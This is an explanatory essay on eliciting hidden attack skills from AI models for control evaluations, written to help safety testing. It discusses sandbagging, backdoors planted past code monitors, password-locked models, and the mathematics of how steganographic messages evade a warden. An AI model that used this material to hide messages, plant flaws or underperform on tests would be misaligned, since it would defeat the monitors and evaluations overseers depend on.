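# Eliciting attack skills that humans cannot demonstrate

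## What does it mean to elicit an attack skill, and why would an evaluator do it?

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. Developers and safety institutes do it before they judge how risky a model is, because a model's first answer to a plain request often falls well short of what it can do with a better prompt, more attempts or some extra training. Some of the skills they test are harmful. For example, an evaluator may ask a model to attack a test system as well as it can, and without being noticed, to learn how dangerous the model would be if it ever attacked a real one.

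Suppose a software company lets a coding model write part of its product, but worries that the model might plant a code backdoor, a deliberate flaw that lets someone misuse the program later. As a safeguard, it runs a monitor, which is a person or program that reads the model's outputs and flags suspicious ones. The company can't tell from ordinary work whether the monitor would catch a backdoor, because a lack of alarms could mean either that the model never tried to plant one or that the monitor missed it. To test the monitor, the company builds a copy of its coding environment with nothing real at stake, asks or trains a model to plant flaws there, and counts how many get past the monitor.

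A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the model tried to defeat them. The red team, the people who play the attacker, prepare an attack policy, which is a model prompted or trained to stand in for one that is trying to cause harm. The same set-up works for other covert skills, such as steganography, which means hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. A model might use steganography to pass information without the monitor noticing.

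Companies already rely on such safeguards. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened and red-teamed its research environments and extended its monitoring. Companies also rely on claims about what their models cannot do. In a pilot report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that the model lacked the ability to carry out complex sabotage reliably and undetected, though it did not think this sufficient on its own. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, which similarly claimed that limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult for it while security and monitoring are in place.

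*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the ways a developer might argue that a system is safe, and distinguishes between inability arguments and control arguments. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument relies on the safeguards around the system. Both are unfounded unless someone has made a serious effort to elicit the harmful behaviour from the model.

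### Having a skill and showing it

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy that a system has the ability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the ability) from performance (successfully displaying it). An evaluator observes only performance and has to infer competence from it, and this inference is safe only if the model was, in some sense, trying.

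A model that has a skill will score low on a test of it if it doesn't try. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by Clymer published by the AI control group Redwood Research, lists three ways this could happen. The model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability, perhaps to look safer than it is. It might have picked up an aversion to harmful tasks that persists even after its developers have trained it to comply with every request. Or it might imitate people. Told to fool a detector, it might write what a human would write if given that instruction, even though it could do better by working out how to complete the task. Only sandbagging involves any strategy on the model's part.

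In Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, Shlegeris and Stastny also distinguish between a model that hides an ability it already has and one that deliberately fails to acquire an ability. Both are problems for someone who wants a model to do useful research, but an evaluator testing attack skills worries mainly about hidden abilities, since a model cannot attack its developers with a skill it never learned. If the evaluator trains a model to attack and its score rises, however, the training may have uncovered an old skill or taught a new one, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone. Overestimating the model's ability is safer than underestimating it, but it can still lead a company to restrict a model for an ability it would not have had in deployment.

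### From a test to an estimate of risk

Clymer defines a capability evaluation as one that produces a numerical upper limit on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. This usually takes four steps, which for the software company would be as follows.

1. Specify a risk metric. The company might choose the number of backdoors that the model inserts into its code per month.
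2. Construct a proxy task. The company cannot run the test on its real product, so it writes programming problems that resemble the real work, or contain easier pieces of it, and puts the monitor in place.
3. Elicit. The red team gets the best attacks it can out of the model on these problems.
4. Extrapolate. From the share of attacks that went unnoticed, the company estimates a limit for the deployment itself, with its larger volume of code and its different tasks.

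An error in the third step is particularly hard to repair because the extrapolation starts from the elicited score. Although careful statistics can compensate for having few test problems, they cannot account for attacks that the model could have made but did not.

The "best attacks" in step three can mean two things, depending on whom the company fears. The first, which Clymer calls human-bounding elicitation, puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, training it further or building tools around it. The red team stands in for those adversaries, so whether it is good enough depends on how its labour and skill compare with theirs. His example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists it represents. It does not outclass the whole open-source community, whose methods keep improving.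 A developer that has kept the model on its own servers can respond by repeating the evaluation as new methods appear. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise treats elicitation as a way to model attackers who vary in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing resources.

Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns the model's own behaviour. A new cue in deployment might trigger dangerous behaviour that never appeared during testing, and the evaluator wants an upper bound on how bad that behaviour could be. The software company is in this position, since it fears that its coding model might act dangerously without any outsider manipulating it. The red team therefore has to build an attack policy at least as dangerous as the real model would be at its worst. Counting contractors does not help much here, because a hundred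 skilled people may still fail to think of the approach that suits the model best.

### What a weak attempt hides

An invented example shows how far a weak red team can mislead an evaluator. Suppose an attacker must take three separate actions, all unnoticed by the monitor, to seriously harm the company. If each action goes unnoticed with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attack succeeds with probability *p*³.

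The red team writes a quick prompt, and the resulting attack policy goes unnoticed 20% of the time on each action. An attack that takes three unnoticed actions then succeeds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. This is below the company's limit of 1%, so the company deploys the model. But if the same model, at its best, would go unnoticed 90% of the time on each action, the attack would succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, approximately. The model and the monitor are the same in both calculations. In that case, by understating the model's skill at a single action by a factor of 4.5, the red team has led the company to understate its risk by a factor of about 91.

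Smaller errors matter too. If a red team reached 70% when the truth was 90%, it would report a risk of 34%, less than half the real one. The assumption of independence may also make the risk look lower than it is, because a monitor that has missed one action may well miss similar ones. In the extreme case, where it misses either all three actions or none, the clumsy attacker with a 20% chance of evading it on each action succeeds in 20% of tries.

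The gap between a casual attempt and a serious one varies by task, but it can be large. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, cites work by METR on certain tasks that require a model to act over many steps. On those tasks, ability varied much more with elicitation than with model version. These findings concern general performance, not how much better a model gets at going unnoticed, but they make it hard to treat a first attempt as a fair sample of what a model can do.

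Developers sometimes find that their own attempt to elicit a skill was too weak. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's (2026) report on its pre-release tests, includes a sabotage test of whether the model could take rare harmful actions at the strategically best frequency. The model did so poorly that Anthropic described it as "clearly under-elicited" on the task and admitted that it had no other test readily available. The critical essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes both statements and concludes that this profile, the most dangerous one, is explicitly unmeasurable. That goes further than Anthropic's admission, because a better test might still give a usable result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, would act as though future models had the ability, since a model with something to hide has an incentive to fail such tests. His response is more useful to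 a company that has to decide before a better test exists.

Clymer's definition calls for an upper limit, but other writers describe the same evaluations as lower limits. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's evaluation measures only what its own prompts, software and training budget brought out, and that an outsider with better tools can exceed it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a formal model of testing to reach a similar conclusion, that behaviour gives no upper limit on ability unless the model cooperates. These views are closer than they look, because a test result alone establishes that the model can do at least this well. Treating the result as an upper limit requires a further argument that the elicitation left little undiscovered, and Clymer's essay is largely about what that argument would have to contain.

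For the same reason, a score means little to a reader who does not know how the evaluator obtained it. *Frontier Lag* states that a claim about ability that omits the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports state the elicitation procedure and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to the risk.

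### Prompts, examples and rewards

An evaluator can elicit a skill in three main ways. With prompting, the evaluator leaves the model unchanged and searches for the instructions, tools and supporting software that help it perform best. With supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model further on demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well, until it learns to reproduce them. With reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task, and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely.

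In a typical round of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at one task, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. The simplest version trains only on the best attempt. A score that comes from an automatic check, such as a test that code passes or fails, is called a verifiable reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the correctness of a mathematical proof as another example.

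The methods also differ in where their training data comes from. Shlegeris and Stastny call data "on-policy" if the model in training produced it, and "off-policy" if it came from elsewhere, such as from people or another model. A model is often the cheapest source of good data about its own task, and sometimes the only source of data better than people can supply. For example, the Go program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength by learning from games it generated itself. This is a problem for an evaluator who suspects the model, because the quality of on-policy data depends on that model.

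Much of what companies report is prompting in this broad sense. The EU's AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to both likely misusers and the model's expected use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared company documents against that requirement. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported using repeated attempts, tools and supporting software, with Google DeepMind allowing 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" variants, which they had trained to comply without refusing. For GPT-5, OpenAI said which kinds of evaluation used repeated attempts and tools, but not which used supporting software, prompting or custom training (including the helpful-only variants).

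Clymer describes when prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. The developer lists the ways the model might underperform and argues that helpful-only training removes most of them. This argument works for habits that appear across many tasks. A model that generally holds back on harmful requests will also do so during helpful-only training, and a few dangerous tasks there will probably train the habit out. But the argument fails if the model underperforms only on a few important tests, because that behavior never appears during training. The developer must then show that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely, or train the model on the dangerous task itself.

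Training on the task can support a stronger conclusion. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that a developer has a better case for safety if a dangerous ability fails to appear even after reinforcement learning meant to elicit it, although a model could in principle distort that training by choosing which attempts to make. Supervised fine-tuning is less vulnerable to this because the model does not generate the training data. But it needs demonstrations, and people can rarely write good ones for attacks that go unnoticed.

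## Why can people rarely write good examples of attacks that go unnoticed?

To bring out a model's best performance by imitation, an evaluator needs demonstrations about as good as what the model could do by itself. This is easy for chess, because grandmasters have left plenty of recorded games. A software company that wants its coding model to plant backdoors in a test system has no such collection. Someone would have to write each example, which needs a programming problem and a solution that does its job, contains a working backdoor, and does not get flagged by the monitor. If the model could have planted a better backdoor than the one in the example, training it to copy the example may teach it to do worse than it can.

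### What a human demonstrator lacks

The simplest reason is that people may lack the model's skills. Clymer's essay for Redwood Research describes two versions of this gap. A model might be broadly superhuman, so that people could neither produce its best work nor recognise it as good. Or it might be weaker than people overall but have a particular advantage. For example, a model trained on much of the internet might identify who runs an anonymous account from the style of the posts, while a person testing the model in a hurry would probably never find this out. Such advantages matter a lot for covert attacks, which can succeed because the model has one piece of information that the monitor lacks. But Clymer doesn't measure how common these advantages are, and for ordinary programming the company can hire an expert to write the examples.

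Even an expert may demonstrate a way of working that doesn't suit an AI. Clymer cites RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that both people and AI agents have attempted. Solvers can call a scoring function to measure how good their current solution is, and by Clymer's account the agents called it about eight times as often as the people did. The agents also relied on far more written reasoning than a person would produce. This makes sense for a machine that can try something, check it and start again with little effort. Training the agents to copy people, who check less often, might make them perform worse.

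The comparison shows that agents and people work differently, but it didn't include agents retrained on human solutions, so it can't show that imitation would hurt the agents. The habit also may not carry over to attacks, because a model planting a backdoor in a real product would have no scoring function for checking whether the monitor was about to raise an alarm. The figure is best read as an illustration of how much a model's natural approach can differ from a person's.

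Shlegeris and Stastny apply the same idea to hacking. A model trained on records of human hackers might fail to hack as well as a person, even though it could have succeeded by dividing the task into different pieces or reasoning about it in a way that no human hacker would. An evaluator might then wrongly conclude that the model lacks the skill. Better human examples would not prevent this mistake, because they would still show how humans hack. It might help to watch how the model approaches harmless problems and write the demonstrations in that style, although a covert task may require habits that harmless problems never bring out.

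Another obstacle is that many current models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and their performance depends partly on it. To show such a model how to do a task, a person would have to write the reasoning as well as the answer. Shlegeris and Stastny think these chains are too expensive to get from anything but a reasoning model, and they expect similar difficulties with tasks that an AI agent carries out over many steps. They give no figures, but as an invented example, if a chain runs to 20,000 words and a careful writer produces 500 words an hour, the chain takes 40 hours to write, not counting any time spent improving the attack itself. Two hundred examples would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's working time.

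A person can do this with less effort by inserting short passages of good reasoning into a chain that the model otherwise writes itself, or by demonstrating only some parts of a long task. In mathematics, a developer who already has the correct answer can write reasoning that leads to it, though Shlegeris and Stastny warn that such reasoning may not represent the process the model should follow. Attacks pose a further difficulty because the developer has no known answer to work from. Somebody has to devise a flaw that gets past the monitor before anyone can write the reasoning that leads to it.

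The evaluator may also not know which strategy to demonstrate. This would be a problem even if people could carry out every strategy well, because a model's abilities are uneven. Clymer gives the example of steganography. There are many ways to hide a message, a model might be much better at some than at others, and people might not be able to guess which. Suppose a covert task has 50 plausible approaches, only one of which suits the model, and the red team has time to write examples of five. If the team chooses at random, it will include the right one only 10% of the time.

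The red team could have the model try each approach briefly, and then the team could write examples only for the promising ones. Such a trial takes little effort and would probably be enough for many skills. It would mislead the red team if the model needed practice to become good at an approach, or if it deliberately did badly at the approach it was most trying to hide.

These causes can occur separately. A company that hires the world's best security engineers has dealt with the skill gap, but its engineers will still approach the task as people do, take a long time to write out their reasoning, and have to guess what suits the model.

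### Backdoors that people have written

People can still write convincing backdoors. The Underhanded C Contest, which took place in most years between 2005 and 2015, invited programmers to write C code that looked clear and innocent but did something harmful. The organisers gave entrants a simple data-processing problem and a hidden aim, such as miscounting votes or skimming money from financial transactions. Each round lasted about three months.

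An arms-control organisation sponsored the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which concerned software for checking nuclear warheads. The judges' criteria included brevity, readability and plausible deniability, meaning that someone who found the flaw might still take it for an honest mistake, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative reported in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. In *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016), the organiser, Scott Craver, counted more than 40 submissions and described them all as high quality.

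The contest is good evidence that skilled people can do this given time and a well-defined problem, but it also suggests that examples accumulate slowly. All 40 or so programs solved the same problem, and about a third relied on the same kind of trick, so there were fewer separate ideas than entries. A paid team would probably produce more than volunteers competing for a $1,000 prize. But it would also have to cover many programming problems, since a model that has seen one problem solved 40 times may learn little about planting flaws in other programs.

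The best-known recent case outside a contest is the backdoor in xz Utils, a data-compression program that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan added it in February 2024, at the end of a campaign that had lasted more than two years. The backdoor received the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10, but Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered it in March, before most systems in everyday use had installed the affected versions.

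Jia Tan, who may have been one person or several, spent much of the two-year campaign gaining the project's trust and the right to publish new versions, while other accounts pressured the original maintainer. The two years are therefore not a measure of how long the code took to write. A company's coding model starts with the access that Jia Tan had to earn, so the case is a better guide to what a determined human group can achieve than to how much work an evaluator would need to put into each example.

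Researchers have tried to collect backdoors, but their collections are small. For *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) needed backdoored programs to test a detection tool. They found that reports of backdoors were scarce, and often pointed to samples that had since disappeared or that ran only on old devices. They investigated 15 reports in depth and kept seven. Of the other eight, they could not obtain the samples for four, and two depended on software and hardware that they could not reproduce. One turned out not to be a backdoor, and they left out the last, the xz case, because their tool could not have triggered it in a reasonable time.

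To get more variety, they asked a colleague who had not worked on the tool to write new backdoors by hand, which brought the total to 17. They describe this as the largest collection anyone had used to evaluate backdoor detection. They also say that planting a non-trivial backdoor in arbitrary code is hard, and that no tool existed to do it automatically. An earlier group of researchers had solved the same problem by asking students to write backdoors.

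Collections of malicious software in general are larger. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) gathered 174 malicious packages that attackers had used between November 2015 and November 2019, or between three and four a month. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that other programmers download and build on, and these came from the public libraries for three popular programming languages. The total may include packages whose code nobody tried to make look innocent to a careful reader. The company would get most of the value from whichever packages would have passed a review.

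### The cases that somebody caught

A bigger collection of backdoors would not necessarily be better. Apart from examples that researchers or contestants wrote, the public record contains only backdoors that somebody found. If better-hidden backdoors are harder to find, the record will contain too few of them.

Suppose attackers have planted 100 backdoors, 80 crude and 20 subtle. Investigators eventually find half of the crude ones but only one in twenty of the subtle ones. The public record then contains 40 crude backdoors and one subtle one, so subtle backdoors make up 20% of all backdoors but only about 2% of the known ones. A model that learned from this record would mostly learn to plant crude backdoors, which investigators are more likely to find.

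Nobody knows what share of backdoors stays hidden, because the hidden ones can't be counted. But there are reasons to think the share is not negligible. Kokkonis and colleagues note that checking a program for backdoors takes an expert long and painstaking work, so often nobody does it. The discovery of the xz backdoor also owed a good deal to luck. Freund was investigating why a test version of Linux had become slower, not reviewing the code for security, when he traced the problem to xz.

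That last case could also suggest the opposite, that even a well-resourced attacker makes a mistake that gives the attack away. If every backdoor has some such defect, the publicly known ones are less unusual than they look, but one case cannot show that every backdoor does. The cautious assumption for an evaluator is that the model might hide a backdoor better than the attackers in the public record did.

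Researchers can add a further bias when they choose which examples to include. Kokkonis and colleagues left out the xz backdoor, which was reasonable because they wanted to compare detection tools on cases that such tools could in principle handle. Their own tool found all 17 of the remaining backdoors, in an hour and a half on average. But a red team that used the collection as training material would not learn from xz, the most elaborate example.

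Nobody has to search for the flaw in a backdoor that was written to order, because its author says where it is. The contest entries are the clearest example, but nobody tested them under the conditions that matter to the company. The judges knew that every entry contained something malicious, and the programs were short. An AI monitor reading thousands of ordinary changes to a large product might notice different things than those judges would.

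Published examples of both kinds become less useful with age. Once a backdoor is famous, the training data for a company's models, including the monitor, probably contains descriptions of it. An attack policy that reproduced a famous flaw would mainly test whether the monitor had memorized it. The company would still need new examples, and having to check each one against its own monitor would be a separate difficulty.

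So backdoor examples are scarce mostly because they take a lot of work to write and people don't produce enough variety. One person can still write a good backdoor, and another can judge it and help improve it. People can't do this with steganography.

### Why hidden messages are harder

The standard description of steganography is the prisoners' problem, which Simmons (1984) set out in *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel*. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads all their messages and will stop the plan if anything looks coded or suspicious. Encryption alone doesn't help them, because the warden can still see that they are hiding something. They need to exchange messages that look ordinary. In an AI company, the model would be the sender, another copy of it might be the receiver, and the monitor would be the warden.

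Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, proposed a mathematical solution. As he later summarised in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a channel that seemed to carry only open messages could also carry hidden ones. Under fairly reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel could be as difficult as breaking the cipher the system relied on. The prisoners' safety in this scheme comes from the difficulty of this computation, so neither of them needs to be a gifted writer.

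A later definition explains why a gifted writer would struggle. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden sees a text and has to decide which of two sources it came from, a sender with nothing to hide or a sender with a hidden message. For each possible text *x*, let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the innocent sender would write it, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the sender with a hidden message would. Cachin measures the difference between the two sources by their relative entropy:

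*D* = the sum over all *x* of *P*(*x*) × log₂(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

The logarithm measures how strongly a text suggests an innocent sender. If an innocent sender is twice as likely to write the text as someone hiding a message, it provides one bit of evidence, and if four times as likely, two bits. Relative entropy is the average of this evidence over ordinary texts. When it is zero, both sources produce every text with the same probability, so the warden can only guess, and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure. The closer relative entropy is to zero, the more secure the system is.

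The definition leads to a guarantee about how often the warden will fail. Suppose that he never raises a false alarm, so that ordinary text passes with probability 1. Text with a hidden message passes with some smaller probability, *β*, which is his chance of missing it. Now consider only whether a text passes or sets off the alarm, and forget everything else about it. The relative entropy between the two sources, measured on this one fact, is log₂(1/*β*). Forgetting details can never increase relative entropy, so log₂(1/*β*) is at most *D*. Rearranged, this gives

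*β* ≥ 2^(−*D*)

With no false alarms, the chance of being missed is at least 2^(−D), where D is the relative entropy in bits. Suppose the sender keeps the relative entropy to 0.01 bits per message. If the messages are independent, their relative entropies add up, so the guarantee weakens with each message, as follows.

| Messages sent | Total relative entropy | Guaranteed chance that the warden misses them all |
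|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 bits | 93.3% |
| 100 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 500 | 5 bits | 3.1% |

The final column shows the sender's guaranteed minimum chance that the warden misses every message. After 500 messages, this minimum is 3.1%, but the real chance might be much higher. A warden who can never risk a false alarm may hardly catch anything, because almost any message could have come from an innocent person.

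A warden who tolerates a few false alarms is in a stronger position. By Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, if he accepts a small fixed rate of them and uses the best possible test, his chance of missing a long series of messages eventually falls at about the rate in the table, halving with each additional bit. So the weaker guarantee reflects a real danger for the sender, at least against a warden who knows what both kinds of text look like, as Cachin's definition assumes. Most real monitors know much less and will miss more.

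A single habit of style, such as opening a message with a question, can be enough to exceed the limit of 0.01 bits. Suppose an innocent sender does this in 10% of messages and a sender with something to hide does it in 14%. No reader would notice the difference in any one message, but the relative entropy from this habit is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.14) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.86), or just over 0.01 bits. The sender would also have to match every other habit, including sentence length, the choice between similar words, punctuation, and how these vary together.

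People don't know how often they use most words, and they can't adjust one word's frequency by a few percentage points by hand while holding thousands of others steady. A language model does compute a probability for each possible next word, but it may not be able to control its own writing that precisely either.

Human-written examples have another problem when the attacker is a model. Hidden messages have to blend in with the model's usual writing, since that is what the monitor normally sees. A person's prose differs from a model's in many small ways, even when it hides nothing, so an example that would pass as an innocent note from a colleague could look odd as the model's output. Training on many such examples might teach the model to hide messages in a style that makes them easy to detect.

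A reviewer can also judge a single backdoor by examining it, but can't judge from a single message whether it is well hidden in Cachin's sense. That depends on how often the sender would write each possible text. A hundred messages may each look natural but together contain more questions than the sender would normally ask. The red team cannot fix this by discarding bad examples, because each example may be fine on its own.

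### What a week of human work can buy

Clymer points out, however, that a human can spend a week constructing or evaluating an action that an AI agent generates in five minutes. If that is a 40-hour working week, the person has 480 times as long. With that much extra time, someone much less skilled than the model might still match its best work. Clymer concludes that the gap in general skill may become a problem only once models are highly superhuman.

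This reply is strong for code backdoors, where people can demonstrate the skill at least to some extent. A programmer can write a flaw, test whether it works, show it to colleagues, find out what made them suspicious, and then improve the flaw or abandon it. The Underhanded C Contest gave its entrants about three months, and the results were good enough to worry arms control specialists.

Giving engineers more time works less well when the company needs many examples. At a week per backdoor, one engineer would need about two years to write a hundred, and each example could easily take twice as long if the model also needs written reasoning. Clymer notes that a developer who can produce only a handful of demonstrations may have too few for training to succeed, although even a few imperfect ones can recover some of what a model is holding back. Extra time also improves an engineer's work without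 making the approach any more like the model's.

A week of effort helps much less with steganography. A person might well slip one short message past a busy reader, and the guarantee for a single message is generous anyway. But going unnoticed gets harder as the number of messages grows, even with extra care over each one. That care may even make the messages easier to detect, since one polished for a week is unlikely to read like one a model wrote in seconds.

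People could instead spend the week writing a program that produces the examples. A program can track frequencies that no writer could, which answers the objection about working by hand. But the red team would still have to choose the program's method. If the model were poor at that method, the red team would not know whether it was poor at steganography in general or only at the method they had chosen.

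## How far does training on examples go?

Suppose the red team does manage to write some good examples. Shlegeris and Stastny, in their essay for Redwood Research, give a rule for what supervised fine-tuning on them can guarantee. The trained model will perform at least as well as the lower of two levels, the skill that the examples display and the model's ability to imitate them:

guaranteed performance = min(quality of the examples, ability to imitate them)

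They illustrate this with chess. An evaluator suspects that a model is playing badly on purpose and fine-tunes it on grandmasters' moves. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably never could play at that level. If it now plays like a grandmaster, the evaluator knows only that it can play at least that well. It may have been much stronger before the training, because a model that copies grandmasters faithfully also copies their mistakes.

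Chess ratings illustrate how much this can hide. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should average 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Suppose one model's true rating is 2,500, roughly grandmaster level, and another's is 3,000. If both learn to imitate players rated 2,500, both will test at about 2,500, although at full strength the stronger model could score about 95% against the weaker one.

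The software company faces the same problem with backdoors. If the red team's examples go unnoticed 60% of the time and the model copies them perfectly, the company will measure 60%, even if the model could do better with its own ideas. The attack described earlier needs three unnoticed actions, so the company would estimate its risk at 22%. For a model that goes unnoticed 90% of the time, the risk would be 73%.

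The guarantee also covers only tasks that resemble the examples. Training might stop a model from holding back on any task, or it might only teach the model not to hold back on inputs like the examples. Either result is good enough if the test closely matches the examples. But an evaluator with very few examples of attacks may have to train on one kind of task and test on another, and a model that learned only the narrower lesson might still hold back on the test.

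### A skill behind a password

To test how well fine-tuning works, researchers need a model with a hidden skill whose true level they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. These password-locked models do well on a task only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to measure a model's full skill, then check how much of that skill they can recover without the password.

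Each lock involved two models. The strong one had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the weak one usually had 1 billion. Both are small by current standards. The researchers trained the strong model to do the task well, and trained the weak one to imitate it so that its answers would at least be real attempts. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the strong model on a mixture of the two models' answers:

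- If the problem came without the password, the copy learned to give the weak model's answer.
- If the problem came with the password, the copy learned to give the strong model's answer.

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which appeared before and after the problem. To stop the copy from treating any odd sentence as the password, the researchers put a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, into 80% of the problems paired with weak answers.

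They then fine-tuned the locked models on good examples, as an evaluator who doesn't know the password might. The table gives the results for the four main tasks.

| Task | Problems | Source of the good examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Often one, for most of the skill |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Often one, for most of the skill |
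| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Explanations by GPT-4, which had inserted the errors | A few, but a large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 15,439 | The answer key | A few hundred, for most of the skill |

On the first three tasks, 512 examples worked little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more examples because a written answer is more informative and harder to memorise than a single letter. With four options, the correct letter carries at most two bits, while a page of mathematical working carries far more. Examples of backdoors are also long answers, so on this evidence a red team might not need many of them if they are good.

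The skill also returned on problems unlike the examples. The researchers trained the model on 512 examples from a single area, such as one branch of mathematics, one level of difficulty or one group of academic subjects, and tested it on the other areas. They also locked a model on both code and mathematics and trained it on only one of them. The model usually recovered as much skill as it did with examples from every area, though this varied between subjects on the multiple-choice questions. The skill returned even when each area had a different password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. The researchers suggest that giving true answers in general may remain more natural to the model than giving true answers in, say, biology alone.

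The result also held without a password. In another version, the model did well on mathematics problems in English and badly on the same kind of problem in Spanish with different notation. Training on a few good examples in Spanish was enough to bring out its ability on those problems.

### Weak examples, and good ones that a model cannot copy

The researchers also tried poorer examples from Llama-7B, a model that often got the answers wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often well below what they could do with the password, and adding more examples did not close the gap. Outperforming Llama-7B is consistent with the rule, which sets only a minimum. It may be too hard for a model to reproduce all of a weaker model's errors. Shlegeris and Stastny accept that an evaluator might hope for this kind of improvement, but they think relying on it is dangerous if the model is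 scheming.

In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills, including cyberattacks, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their Llama-7B result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such tests, because a low score may reflect the limits of the model that supplied the demonstrations.

The remaining gap on code explanations had a different cause. The examples were good, because GPT-4 was explaining errors it had inserted itself, but the locked model still performed much worse than it did with the password. Training on the strong model's answers instead almost closed the gap. The strong model had learned this task partly through reinforcement learning, and the researchers think the locked model could not reproduce GPT-4's explanations well.

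This may be a worse problem for an evaluator than poor examples. Anyone checking the GPT-4 explanations would have found them good and had no warning that they suited the model badly. An evaluator who suspects a real model also cannot switch to the strong model's answers, because those are what the model is withholding. This makes the chess test less conclusive too. A poor result may mean only that the human approach does not suit the model, as with a model trained on records of human hackers.

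### Rewards without examples

In the same study, the researchers asked what an evaluator can do with no good examples but a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. The researchers did not use the password here either.

The simplest method was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, breaking ties at random. They also ran 12 rounds of preference training, in which the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems and was trained to make the better one more likely.

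Both methods recovered most of the hidden skill on code and code explanations, as long as the locked model initially gave good enough answers. They did worse on mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never found a good solution. They failed when the researchers locked a model into producing random text, because it gave no good answers for training to strengthen.

The locked model's initial success rate matters a lot, as an invented example shows. If the model solves 1% of problems, it will get about six right in 640 attempts, and all six will be among the 64 answers that the researchers keep. About 10% of the training answers are then correct, ten times the original rate, and the next round starts from a better model. If the model instead solves only one problem in 100,000, there is only about a 27% chance of seeing even one correct answer in the 32,000 attempts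 across all 50 rounds, unless the model improves for some other reason. If no correct answer appears, every round trains the model on 64 wrong answers.

The researchers also tried scores with more gradations than right or wrong, which made learning somewhat faster. But for code, an older OpenAI model scored the answers, and results eventually got worse because the code it rated highest was not always correct. Training briefly on middling examples first often let reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps.

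### How much a password lock resembles a real case

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why their models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides a skill without being trained to. A password is a simple condition, while a real model might hold back only in some contexts, for complicated reasons. Their weak models had learned to imitate the strong ones, so even the locked answers were sometimes good enough to reward, which might not be true of a real model. The researchers had also trained the hidden skill into the model directly, which may have made it easier to elicit than a skill the model learned by itself.

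Some of the locks appeared to be shallow. On two of the four tasks, the locked model improved slightly when the researchers trained it on more of the weak model's answers, which should have taught it nothing new. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any further training can loosen this kind of lock.

To test a deeper lock, the researchers trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to be locked from the start. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned the skill first and been locked later. The number was still fairly small, which is reassuring, though this was a toy task.

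### Tests on larger models

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues later made hidden skills harder to recover. Prompting alone could still recover them on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on their new type of test model. They recommend fine-tuning as the preferred method whenever an evaluator can use it.

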